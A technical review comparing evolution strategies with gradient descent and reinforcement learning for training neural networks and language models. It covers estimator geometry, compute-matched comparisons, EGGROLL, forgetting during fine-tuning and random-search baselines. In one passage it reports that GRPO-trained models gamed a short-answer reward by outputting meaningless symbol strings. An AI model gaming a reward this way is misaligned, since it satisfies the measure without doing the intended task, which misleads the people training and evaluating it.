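Even when the smoothed gradient and the ordinary one agree, a finite number of copies gives only a rough estimate. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, work out how rough by splitting each perturbation into a part u along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. On a plane, copies score differently only because of u. After the program subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, each copy's weight is therefore about u, and the update is

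(α/N) × (u₁ε₁ + u₂ε₂ + … + u_Nε_N),

where α sets the step size. Along the gradient, the update averages u², which is 1 on average, so it moves a distance of α in the right direction. In each of the other d − 1 directions, it averages N random numbers that have nothing to do with the score, which typically leaves α/√N. Together these sideways movements have a length of about α√((d − 1)/N). When N is far below d, the cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient is therefore about

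√(N/d).

The cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient is 1 when they align perfectly and 0 when they are at right angles. For 30 copies and 3 billion parameters, the cosine is √(30/3,000,000,000) = 0.0001, so the update moves 10,000 times as far perpendicular to the gradient as along it.

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured the alignment by using ES to train a network with 3,274,634 parameters to recognise handwritten digits and computing the true gradient at each step. With 10,000 copies per step, the correlation between the ES estimate and the true gradient was 3.9%, and reaching 20% took about 274,000 copies. The formula gives 5.5% and 29% if N is the number of copies, but it fits both measurements closely if N is half that number, as it would be with paired perturbations.

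With a correlation of just 3.9%, ES still reached 96.99% accuracy after 2,000 steps, compared with 98.69% for stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD's gradients are also noisy, since the gradients from two random batches of examples had a correlation of only 39%. Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to the true gradient until its correlation matched that of ES, and got an almost identical learning curve. At the small σ they used, 0.002, ES was in effect gradient descent with a lot of added noise.

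### Useful steps that go mostly sideways

Language models provide a more extreme test. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied ES to all the parameters of models with billions of them, and later work uses as few as 30 copies per step. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared this kind of ES with GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, on a model with 4 billion parameters. In their theory, the movement in directions that don't affect the task is a random walk, so after T steps the weights should have moved a distance of about α√(dT/N). With α = 0.00075 and N = 30, this prediction is remarkably accurate:

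| ES steps | Predicted distance | Measured distance | Distance with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The prediction leaves out the gradient, so nearly all of the distance came from noise. Yet 100 ES steps on an arithmetic puzzle raised accuracy from 20.5% to 75.1%, about the same as GRPO's 74.5%. The noise did lower performance elsewhere. After training on four tasks in turn, the ES model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3%.

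Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and an arithmetic task. For most of the training, all 30 perturbed copies scored worse than their parent, but the parent kept improving. In high dimensions, random perturbations all have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers all the copies' scores by a similar amount. The remaining differences still show which perturbations point uphill. Averaging the perturbations then cancels much of their sideways movement. With their settings, the update was about an eleventh as long as a single perturbation, so the damage from curvature, which grows with the square of the length, was about 120 times smaller.

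Following only the best of the 30 perturbations, shrunk to the length of a normal update, also improved the model, but clearly less than averaging did. On a plane, the best of 30 random perturbations has a u of about 2, which gives a cosine of about 2/√d. Averaging all 30 gives 5.5/√d, and its advantage grows with the number of copies.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same geometry, arguing that updates almost at right angles to the best direction make direct ES ineffective and unstable in large language models, and that the search needs a smaller space. The results above are evidence against the claim that direct ES is ineffective. The claim that it is unstable is better supported, since Hoy and colleagues found that training for 300 steps per task instead of 100 badly damaged performance on earlier tasks.

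### How large the noise can be

More copies reduce the random error in the estimate, but they can't correct a difference between the smoothed gradient and the ordinary one. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, studied this difference as part of the theory behind an ES algorithm called EGGROLL. A typical perturbation has a length of σ√d, so a fixed σ carries copies farther away as the dimension grows. They proved what happens to the average update in three cases:

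- If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, the average update converges to the ordinary gradient.
- If σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, effects of the third and higher derivatives can remain.
- If σ shrinks more slowly than that, the average update can grow without limit, even for some smooth objectives.

The convergence result assumes that the objective is smooth near the current parameters, although it may have jumps farther away. It also assumes that the objective doesn't grow too fast and that the norms of the gradient and the parameter vector stay bounded as d increases.

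A simple objective shows all three cases:

f(x) = x₁ − ½x₁(x₂² + x₃² + … + x_d²).

When every parameter is zero, the slope along x₁ is 1. The average slope over the copies is 1 − ½σ²(d − 1), because each squared term averages σ². With a million parameters, this average is 0.995 when σ is 0.0001, which is close to the local slope, but it falls to 0.5 when σ is 0.001 (equal to 1/√d) and to −49 when σ is 0.01. In the last case, ES would move along x₁ in the opposite direction to the one given by the local slope, even with an unlimited number of copies.

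Practical runs often exceed this scale without this problem. The value of σ√d was about 3.6 in Zhang and colleagues' digit experiment, where ES behaved like noisy gradient descent, and about 84 in Dailey and colleagues' experiments. The theorem describes how σ has to shrink as d grows, but doesn't give a cutoff for a particular network. Divergence also requires third derivatives that add up across many directions, as they do in the example. Sarkar and colleagues point out that higher derivatives tend to shrink as neural networks get wider.

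Dailey and colleagues found that reducing the noise level σ from 0.001 to 0.0001 produced more copies that beat their parent but made training much slower. They attribute the slowdown to random irregularities in the scores, which mask the improvements.

### Proofs that selection follows the gradient

ES averages its copies deliberately, which organisms do not do. But simply accepting or rejecting mutations can also produce a gradient step on average. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a single network that mutates all its weights slightly and keeps the mutation only if the loss U does not increase. For very small mutations, the loss falls only if the mutation's component along the gradient is negative, which happens half the time. Counting rejected mutations as no movement, the average movement is

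−(σ/√(2π)) × ∇U/|∇U|,

or about 0.4σ straight downhill. Mutations at right angles to the gradient are as likely to go one way as the other, so they add noise but cancel on average. The length of the average step doesn't depend on how steep the slope is. If the rule sometimes accepts a harmful mutation, with a probability of e^(−βΔU) for an increase of ΔU in the loss, the average step becomes −(βσ²/2)∇U. This is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

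Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on a network with 90 weights and a deeper one with 7,489 parameters. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs on the small network, or 100 on the large one, followed it closely. The match worsened as mutations grew larger.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, started from a population genetics model in which selection tests each mutation separately. Their algorithm tries a group of random changes and keeps the best. They proved that its step converges to a gradient step as the group grows to infinity and the steps become very small. In practice, a close match would require impractically many candidates, because in 100 dimensions only about one random direction in 10³¹ lies within 30 degrees of the gradient.

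Even so, with only 20 candidates per step, the algorithm trained a network of 9,854 parameters to over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits in 800 steps. Kucharavy and colleagues suggest that many directions are good enough, since SGD's steps also vary widely when its batches are small. They also argue that averaging good mutations is counterproductive because such mutations are nearly at right angles to each other. But random directions in high dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, even when they share a small uphill component. Averaging preserves that component and cancels much of the rest, which fits the finding that averaging beat the best of 30 in language models.

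A proof posted on an online forum uses an even simpler model of natural selection. A parent has two offspring, and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent. The proof assumes a fixed fitness function, a genome made of continuous numbers, tiny mutations that are equally likely in every direction, and no mixing of genes between individuals. By symmetry, the average step must then point along the gradient. The argument also works for larger populations if each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next one arises. If genes mix thoroughly, it can also handle many mutations at once. None of these assumptions is fully true of real organisms, whose fitness often depends on what the rest of the population is doing.

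A critic objected to calling this process equivalent to SGD. SGD's noise comes from the choice of training examples, so it has a structure. Suppose two weights have slopes that average zero over the data but always rise and fall together from one example to the next. SGD will move both weights together, while random mutations will move them independently. The critic added that the model doesn't reproduce SGD's constant learning rate, and that the equivalence holds only for tiny steps, although much of SGD's practical success comes from working with large ones. The critic also found the result unsurprising, because if mutations favour no direction and steps are tiny, the average step can only follow the gradient.

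The proof's author replied that random changes in the environment could produce correlated noise in a more detailed model. The author also argued that SGD differs in step size from popular variants such as Adam, so a similar difference shouldn't exclude evolution from the same broad family. This is a reasonable argument that the methods are related, but the critic is right that it doesn't show they are equivalent. Adam can train a network much faster than SGD, so methods in the same family may still differ in speed.

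### Gradients in population genetics

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from a more general description of evolution. In the Price equation, selection changes a population's average trait by the covariance between fitness and the trait, which measures how far fitter individuals tend to have more of it. The ES formula has the same form, because E[f × ε] is the covariance between a copy's score and its perturbation. Frank writes the change in many kinds of learning as

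Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here f is a force, such as a gradient, M rescales it, b is a bias such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, the population's variation serves as M. Suppose the slope of log fitness is 0.05 for each of two independent traits, and their heritable variances are 4 and 0.01. The average of the first trait rises by 0.2 per generation, while the average of the second rises by only 0.0005. Selection therefore changes traits fastest in directions where individuals already differ.

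Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Frank's law classifies algorithms without showing which evolutionary process could carry them out, and that it adds the noise without deriving it. Grimmer also criticises Whitelam and colleagues for taking their acceptance rule from physics instead of population genetics. Grimmer's own model divides a large asexual population into lineages, each with an average genotype and some variation around it. To leading order, the random drift in a lineage's average must have a variance of

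mutation variance − change in the lineage's variance.

If mutation adds a variance of 0.01 per generation and the lineage's variance falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the drift must have a variance of 0.06. With this drift added as noise, SGD and several more advanced methods faithfully simulate asexual evolution, though Adam's momentum term must be changed first.

This result goes further than the others because it starts from evolutionary theory and specifies the noise. It shows that a computer can simulate evolution using gradients, which it can calculate by backpropagation. It does not give a real population an easy way to obtain those gradients, since the population responds to them only through births and deaths.

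### The same direction at a different cost

Two methods can have the same average step but need very different amounts of computation. Zhang and colleagues estimated that ES would roughly match SGD's accuracy at a correlation of 20%, which took about 274,000 evaluations per step. If a gradient takes as much computation as five evaluations, each ES step takes about 55,000 times as much as an SGD step. In the 90-weight experiment of Whitelam and colleagues, ten mutations corresponded to one gradient step, so the average of 1,000 runs used 10,000 mutations per gradient step. Measuring the slope for each weight separately would have taken 91 evaluations. Each run also lowered the loss by itself, so training the network would not require all 1,000.

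These proofs therefore do not show that evolution is as efficient as gradient descent. People who cite them as evidence for this usually describe the "expected" or "average" step without stating the number of candidates, the dimension and the size of the mutations.

A method can work even if its cosine with the gradient is tiny. Suppose the score is a linear function of 3 billion parameters, and ES and gradient descent take steps of equal length. With 30 copies, the cosine is 0.0001, so ES makes 1/10,000 as much progress per step. It also uses 30 evaluations per step, while computing a gradient takes as much computation as at most about five. ES therefore needs at least 60,000 times as much computation for the same progress. Now suppose that only 100 directions affect the score. The cosine over all 3 billion parameters is still 0.0001, but within those 100 directions it is √(30/129), or 0.48.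 If the steps have equal length within those directions, ES makes about half as much progress per step and needs about 12 times as much computation for the same progress.

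## Running a fair test: neuroevolution and backpropagation at equal compute

How much more computation ES needs than gradient descent depends heavily on how many directions affect the score, which is rarely known in advance. Measuring the difference for a particular task requires training the same network with both methods and recording how much computation each run used.

### Setting up the test

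Both methods should start from the same weights and train the same network, in the same number format, on the same examples. The measure of success must also be the same. One language model may do better than another on the first attempt at a problem but no better when each gets 100 attempts. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) therefore compares models trained with evolution strategies and with reinforcement learning by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

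The next step is to count forward and backward passes. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. A gradient step therefore takes about as much as three forward passes over the batch, while an ES step with 30 copies takes 30, so ten gradient steps use about as much compute as one ES step. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates answers, and the trainer then runs a forward and a backward pass over them. If the trainer uses each answer once, gradient training requires about four times as much arithmetic per answer as ES, which only generates and scores it.

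The amount of arithmetic does not determine running time, however. Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, timed a training step that also estimates curvature. Based on its arithmetic, the step should have taken about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, but it took 2.12 times as long.

Two methods can also rank in opposite orders on hardware hours and wall-clock time. In *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) split a small language model into parts that train separately, mostly without backpropagation. With 256 parts, the model reached a loss of 1.94 in about 16.8 hours, using 4,300 GPU-hours. With two parts, it reached 1.99 in about 17.3 hours, using 34.6 GPU-hours. Researchers should therefore report samples, operations, hardware hours and wall-clock time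 separately.

Both sides also need the same chance to find good settings, such as the learning rate. Chaubard and colleagues gave two designs five settings each, repeated this with three random seeds, and allowed 1.65 GPU-hours per run on identical hardware. The budget was even-handed, but both designs did best at the lowest learning rate tried, so the range was too narrow and an even lower rate might have suited either of them better.

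The best score from many noisy trials is also partly due to luck. In *NeuroEvoBench*, Lange, Tang and Tian tuned evolutionary algorithms with up to 50 trials per task, then reran the best settings with new random seeds. Scores on two arcade games dropped significantly.

### Early tests and a benchmark

In 2016, Morse and Stanley argued in *Simple Evolutionary Optimization Can Rival Stochastic Gradient Descent In Neural Networks* that evolution could compete in high dimensions. According to *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Salimans and colleagues were the first to scale evolution strategies (ES) to deep networks in 2017, matching reinforcement learning in games and simulated control tasks. That same year, Such and colleagues got encouraging results training networks of up to about four million parameters with a genetic algorithm that used only mutation. Later accounts disagree about the population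 sizes in the early ES work. Sarkar and colleagues put the largest population in the Salimans experiments at 1,440, while *Evolution Strategies at Scale* gives 10,000 or more.

Lange and colleagues compared ten evolutionary algorithms on nine tasks that involve evolving the weights of networks with 3,425 to 52,984 parameters. Evolution strategies generally beat genetic algorithms, but no method was best on every task. Most methods found their best settings within 20 trials. Larger populations always helped over a fixed number of generations, but they also used more evaluations, so this doesn't show that they are more efficient. The benchmark has no backpropagation baseline, so it can help researchers choose an evolutionary method for a fair test but can't replace that test.

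### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, made the comparison relevant to modern language models. In its main test, ES fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters using only 30 copies of the model per step. The task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 17 from 49, 41 and 73 by answering 49 − (73 − 41).

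The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved. The tuned reinforcement learning runs used TinyZero and GRPO-Zero, which implement PPO and GRPO. The runs at default settings used a different library, VERL.

| Model | Before training | Best tuned RL | Best RL at default settings | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
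| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

ES did best on all seven models, using the same settings for each. All the methods had the same number of sample evaluations. If each of the 30 copies answered all 200 training puzzles in each of 500 steps, that was 3 million answers per method. Reinforcement learning also runs backward passes, so it did more computation than ES for the same number of samples.

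The tuning was less even. The main text of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* describes a separate settings search for every reinforcement learning experiment, but the appendix lists a search only for TinyZero and GRPO-Zero, covering four combinations. VERL ran at its default settings and still beat the tuned runs on six of the seven models, including the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it scored 43.8%. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing the implementation raised the best reinforcement learning score by 16.2 points, while ES led by only 6.3. Tuning VERL might therefore have closed some of the gaps.

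A replication by Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, gives more reason to suspect the baseline. It used the same ES code and the same GRPO library as the original study. On Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, ES scored 15.2%, close to the original 16.8%, but GRPO scored 37.6% instead of 14.9%. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, ES scored 53.0% and GRPO 56.4%, both far above the original figures. The scores are not strictly comparable, since Abdi and colleagues report the peak accuracy during training. But GRPO's Llama score more than doubled between the two studies, so the implementation and settings probably matter more than the choice between ES and reinforcement learning.

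Abdi and colleagues ran eight comparisons, covering Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO beat ES in seven of them. They describe ES as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, but this leaves out the 22.4-point gap on Countdown with Llama.

Hoy and colleagues tuned both methods, trying three settings for ES and four for GRPO. The methods reached similar accuracy on Countdown, and after 300 steps ES was ahead on all four tasks in the study. But the listed settings imply that ES generated 600,000 answers (30 copies × 200 questions × 100 steps), while GRPO generated 32,000 (8 answers × 200 questions × 20 passes). ES therefore used about 19 times as many answers as GRPO to reach similar accuracy on Countdown, and about 56 times as many in the 300-step runs.

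*Evolution Strategies at Scale* also reports that ES was competitive with three published reinforcement learning models on mathematics benchmarks. This comparison is weaker than the Countdown one because one of the published models was trained on different data, and the ES checkpoints (saved versions of the model) were chosen partly for their scores on the same benchmarks.

### Faster evolution strategies with EGGROLL

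A GPU works fastest when many calculations share the same weights. In ordinary ES, every copy has its own weights, so the GPU uses each weight it fetches from memory in only one multiplication. This makes large populations very slow to evaluate. Sarkar and colleagues designed EGGROLL to solve this problem.

Most of a network's weights form matrices. For a matrix M with m rows and n columns, EGGROLL draws two thin random matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows. Each has only r columns. The perturbation is

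E = ABᵀ/√r.

With r = 1, A and B are simply lists of numbers. If A is (1, −1) and B is (2, 1), the rows of E are (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Multiplying E by the input (3, 1) gives (7, −7). The program can get this result without constructing E. It multiplies the input by B, which gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and then multiplies A by 7. For an input u, a copy's output is therefore

(M + σE)u = Mu + (σ/√r) × A(Bᵀu).

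All the copies can use the same M, and each adds its own correction, which takes little compute to apply. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary ES draws about 16.8 million random numbers per copy, while EGGROLL with r = 1 draws 8,192. The final update can still change the matrix in any direction because it averages many of these simple perturbations.

With billion-parameter models and large populations, EGGROLL trained about a hundred times as fast as ordinary ES. It reached up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it. The simpler perturbations did little harm. Across 16 reinforcement learning tasks, EGGROLL did better than a standard ES on seven, about as well on seven, and worse on two.

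Sarkar and colleagues then compared EGGROLL with GRPO on the same hardware for the same wall-clock time. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on one GPU, while GRPO could generate only 64 because it needs more memory. Over the whole run, EGGROLL generated about 633,000 answers and GRPO about 59,000. EGGROLL also scored higher with a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it generated about 24 times as many answers as GRPO.

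These models belong to the RWKV family, which stores a fixed-size summary of the text so far, leaving memory free for more copies. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the stored information grows with the text. EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally well on Qwen transformers, so EGGROLL's lead seems to depend partly on the type of model.

The table compares one Countdown result from each of the four studies. The arithmetic ratios are rough estimates that assume answers have similar lengths and that each answer requires four times as much arithmetic in reinforcement learning as in ES.

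| Study | Answers, ES to RL | Arithmetic, ES to RL | ES accuracy | RL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qwen-2.5-3B | 1 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 60.5% | 43.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | about 1 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Sarkar and colleagues, RWKV-7 1.5B | 11 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 35% | 23% |
| Hoy and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 19 to 1 | 4.7 to 1 | 75.1% | 74.5% |

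A claim that ES wins "at equal compute" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which quantity was equal. EGGROLL beat GRPO at equal GPU-hours, but it might not have if both methods had generated the same number of answers.

### Pretraining from random weights

Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a language model from scratch. The model was a six-layer recurrent network that did all its calculations with 8-bit integers. With a population of 1,048,576, its test loss (where lower is better) fell to 3.40 bits per byte of text. That was about 5% lower than the 3.58 reached by a six-layer transformer of the same width, trained by backpropagation with the same amount of data per step.

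EGGROLL's run took around 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation's, and the difference in arithmetic was probably even larger. Each step used 16 sequences of text, so backpropagation did the equivalent of 48 forward passes. If every member of the population processed one sequence, EGGROLL did more than a million, or nearly 22,000 times as many. The ratio of GPU-hours may be smaller because a batch of 16 sequences leaves much of a GPU idle and because 8-bit arithmetic is fast.

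The two runs also differed in architecture and number format, and the transformer used plain SGD rather than AdamW, the version of Adam that is standard for pretraining language models. The result therefore can't show which method trains a given network better. It shows that ES can train from scratch a network that ordinary backpropagation can't handle directly. It also shows that extra computation can partly make up for a shortage of data, since EGGROLL did much worse on the same data with a population of two.

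Chaubard and colleagues reproduced EGGROLL with ordinary 32-bit numbers on a recurrent model with 8.44 million parameters. After about 150 GPU-hours, the model's loss was 2.21 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A simpler method, which scores pairs of opposite perturbations as MeZO does, reached between 2.00 and 2.11 on the same budget. EGGROLL's speed did not give it an advantage here, though 8-bit arithmetic might have made it faster. This comparison did not include backpropagation, and the training text was different, so these losses are not evidence about the earlier gap between 3.40 and 3.58.

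### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage a model's old abilities without lowering its accuracy on the new task. Abdi and colleagues trained a Qwen model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. With ES, Countdown accuracy almost stopped rising after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. ES changed most of the weights, while GRPO left about 95% of them almost unchanged.

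Hoy and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a Llama model on four tasks in turn. With ES, the model's accuracy on Countdown fell from 37.4% after training on that task to 20.3% after training on the other three. With GRPO, it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. These figures come from one run of each method, but ES also lost about ten points on Countdown across three runs with a Qwen model.

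Other results are more favourable to ES. On a test of following instructions, the Qwen model gained 2.2 points with ES and lost 1.3 with GRPO. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* trained a model to give short answers and measured how far its output probabilities moved from the original model's. At a reward of about 0.88, the shift was 0.27 with ES and 1.38 with GRPO, but this experiment had only two training questions. How much a model forgets seems to depend on the task and on how long training continues. A fair test should check old abilities and use the same stopping rule for both methods, such as stopping when accuracy on the new task levels off.

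### Why studies need different population sizes

Some studies fine-tune language models with a single perturbation per step, while others need about 30. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* attributes most of this difference to the reward and how the program rescales it.

The usual training loss changes slightly with almost any change to the weights, so even one perturbation gives some information. A reward that only counts right answers often gives two perturbed copies of the model the same score, and a tie gives no information. If two copies each have a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of each other, they tie 82% of the time on one question and 24% of the time on a batch of 16. Real copies tend to get the same questions right, so ties are more common. The study's formula for the chance of a tie was off by 0.02 on average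 across 12 configurations.

Rescaling the scores causes another problem when there are only two copies. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns any two unequal scores into +1 and −1, so a copy that gets one more question right, perhaps by luck, moves the weights as far as one that gets 50 more right. Performance had collapsed or declined with rescaling, but when the experimenters turned it off, a population of two improved the model on both GSM8K and a question-classification task.

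If ES fails with a small population, that doesn't prove it needs a large one. The results come from models that were already fairly good at the task, and every copy of a weaker model might score zero.

### Why reinforcement learning is an easier rival

ES competes well with reinforcement learning because both have to learn from scores. GRPO generates several answers to a problem, scores them, and makes those above the group's average more likely. GRPO estimates its gradient from those scores, so the estimate is noisy, as it is in ES.

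Reinforcement learning and ES have different sources of noise. In reinforcement learning, the model makes a random choice for every token (a word or part of a word), so a 1,000-token answer involves 1,000 random choices but gets only one score. If the choices contribute independently, an answer ten times as long makes the estimate about 3.2 times as noisy. In the ES experiments, each copy of the model always picked the most likely token, so the only randomness was in its weights. The noise in ES depends on how many directions of change in the weights affect the score. Fine-tuning on long reasoning problems suits ES because the answers are long and a pretrained model seems to have relatively few such directions.

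*Evolution Strategies at Scale* offers a similar explanation. It adds that ES may benefit from smoothing out a jagged reward, but acknowledges that direct evidence is still missing. It also reports that the reward for short answers varied 15.5 times as much between GRPO runs as between ES runs, though that figure compares the least consistent GRPO setting with the most consistent ES setting. Between the settings with the highest rewards, the ratio is about 5. Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited the reward on this task by producing short strings of meaningless symbols, while models trained with ES did not. One possible reason is that ES favours weights whose neighbours also score well, which would rule out a trick that works only for one exact set of weights.

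In supervised training, ES loses this advantage because backpropagation can compute the exact gradient for a batch. Ma and colleagues trained a model with 355 million parameters from scratch using pairs of scores, as MeZO does. Its loss stalled near 8.5, while AdamW brought the loss below 3.0 in the same number of steps. At a loss of 8.5, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 4,900, compared with about 1 in 20 at a loss of 3.0. The two methods' steps did not use equal compute, but this hardly matters because the score-only run made almost no progress after the first few thousand steps.

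Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of parameters being trained, since fine-tuning can change a small subset of the weights, while pretraining has to change them all. This can't be the whole explanation, because both MeZO and ES have fine-tuned all the weights of models with billions of parameters. The starting point probably matters too, since random weights are not close to a good solution.

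Scores can still help in pretraining if they supplement the gradient. Ma and colleagues used them to estimate how sharply the loss curves along each parameter, and adjusted the gradient step accordingly. This cut the time a 770-million-parameter model took to reach the same loss from 7.5 hours with AdamW to 3.9 hours. Each step needed 1,024 extra forward evaluations, which the method runs on machines that would otherwise be idle. The method therefore saves wall-clock time, but not necessarily computation.

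## Checking against random search and guess-and-check

Comparing two methods at equal compute shows which did better, but the task may have been so easy that neither was needed. A simple baseline can reveal this. The simplest is to draw N candidates independently at random and keep the best.

Taking the best of N random draws gains about log₂ N bits on any problem. One more draw is as likely as any of the others to be the best of the N + 1, so it beats the previous best with probability 1/(N + 1). The best of 1,000 draws therefore gains about 10 bits, and the best of a million about 20, whatever the problem's dimension.

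Random search is hard to beat when good candidates are common. If one candidate in 500 is good enough, 1,000 random draws find at least one 86% of the time. An elaborate optimizer that succeeds in 90% of its runs with the same number of evaluations is only slightly better. But each further bit of optimization halves the share of candidates that qualify, so random search needs twice as many draws. In the guessing game with 100 hidden binary digits, the best of a million random strings typically matches about 74, while flipping each digit in turn and keeping the changes that help matches all 100 within 101 evaluations.

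Many papers use the name "random search" for a stronger method that, like MeZO, moves step by step and estimates the slope from pairs of scores. Its success doesn't show that blind guessing would have worked.

### Random search on simulated robots

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht tested this local kind of search on six tasks in which a simulated body learns to swim, hop, run or walk. Their controller was a single matrix that turned measurements of the body's state into movements, with no neural network. They started from a matrix of zeros and refined the search in a few ways, such as putting all the measurements on a common scale and ignoring the directions with the worst scores.

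The table gives the average number of episodes (complete attempts at the task) that each method needed to reach a set reward. It shows the best of four versions of random search and the better of two versions of natural gradients, a gradient-based method.

| Task | Random search | Natural gradients | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | 1,450 | not reached |
| Hopper | 1,973 | 8,640 | 10,000 |
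| HalfCheetah | 1,707 | 6,000 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 24,000 | 25,680 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 20,800 | 30,000 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

Random search also needed little computation. On the humanoid task, it took a median of 21 minutes on 48 processors, or about 16 processor-hours, compared with 240 for OpenAI's evolution strategy. Part of the difference came from the controller, which was a single matrix and took much less computation than a network. On HalfCheetah, however, a gradient-based method called soft actor-critic did better, with a reward of about 11,500 after 10 million simulator steps, compared with 5,024 for random search.

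These results exposed weaknesses in the benchmarks. A linear controller could earn high rewards on all six tasks, so the tasks did not need neural networks. On the humanoid task, the simulator gave 5 points for every time step without a fall, so a body that stood still for 1,000 steps scored nearly 5,000. Earlier studies had used 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success, but Mania and colleagues considered these thresholds meaningless as tests of walking.

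Results also depended on the random seed. Researchers usually reported three to six runs, each with a different seed. With 100 seeds, random search succeeded about 70% of the time on five tasks but only 20% of the time on Walker2d, where the average over three seeds had seemed respectable.

Mania and colleagues also objected that published episode counts leave out the episodes spent on tuning. Someone who tries enough step sizes can find one that solves a simple problem in a single step, but a fair count would include the steps used in all the failed tries. Their own table has the same problem, because they chose their settings using the same three seeds on which they reported results. They also removed the survival bonus while training their own method, and took the figures for competing methods from other papers. The episode counts are therefore weaker evidence than the finding that such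 a simple controller was enough.

Random search may have done well for the same reason that ES does well on long answers. In an example from *Exploration in Action Space* (2020), varying the controller's parameters means searching only 17 dimensions, compared with 6,000 for varying every action. On a control problem with only three state variables, Mania and colleagues found that fitting a model of the system to data and computing the controller from it took orders of magnitude fewer samples than random search.

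### Guessing all of a network's weights

Independent guessing can also help explain *generalization*, the ability of trained networks to work on examples they have never seen. A large network can fit its training examples in many ways, and some of them fail badly on new examples. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that an image network generalized far better than a linear model when trained with each of 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient methods. This challenges the view of many researchers that gradient descent favours the fits that generalize well.

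In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) went further and removed the optimizer almost entirely. Their guess-and-check method, detailed in the slides *Loss landscape is all you need*, draws every weight at random, tests the network on the training examples, and starts again unless it gets them all right. The network, a version of LeNet with more than 10,000 parameters, learned to distinguish two kinds of image using 2 to 32 training examples. The guessed networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by SGD with a similar loss, even though a network of this size can fit the training set and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

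Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis* to explain this. It holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more of the weight space than those that don't, so even a random search that fits the data will usually find weights that generalize. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues estimated how often SGD arrives at each function that fits the data. These frequencies closely tracked the probability of getting the same function from random weights that fit the data, so they also concluded that SGD is "not itself the primary source of inductive bias".

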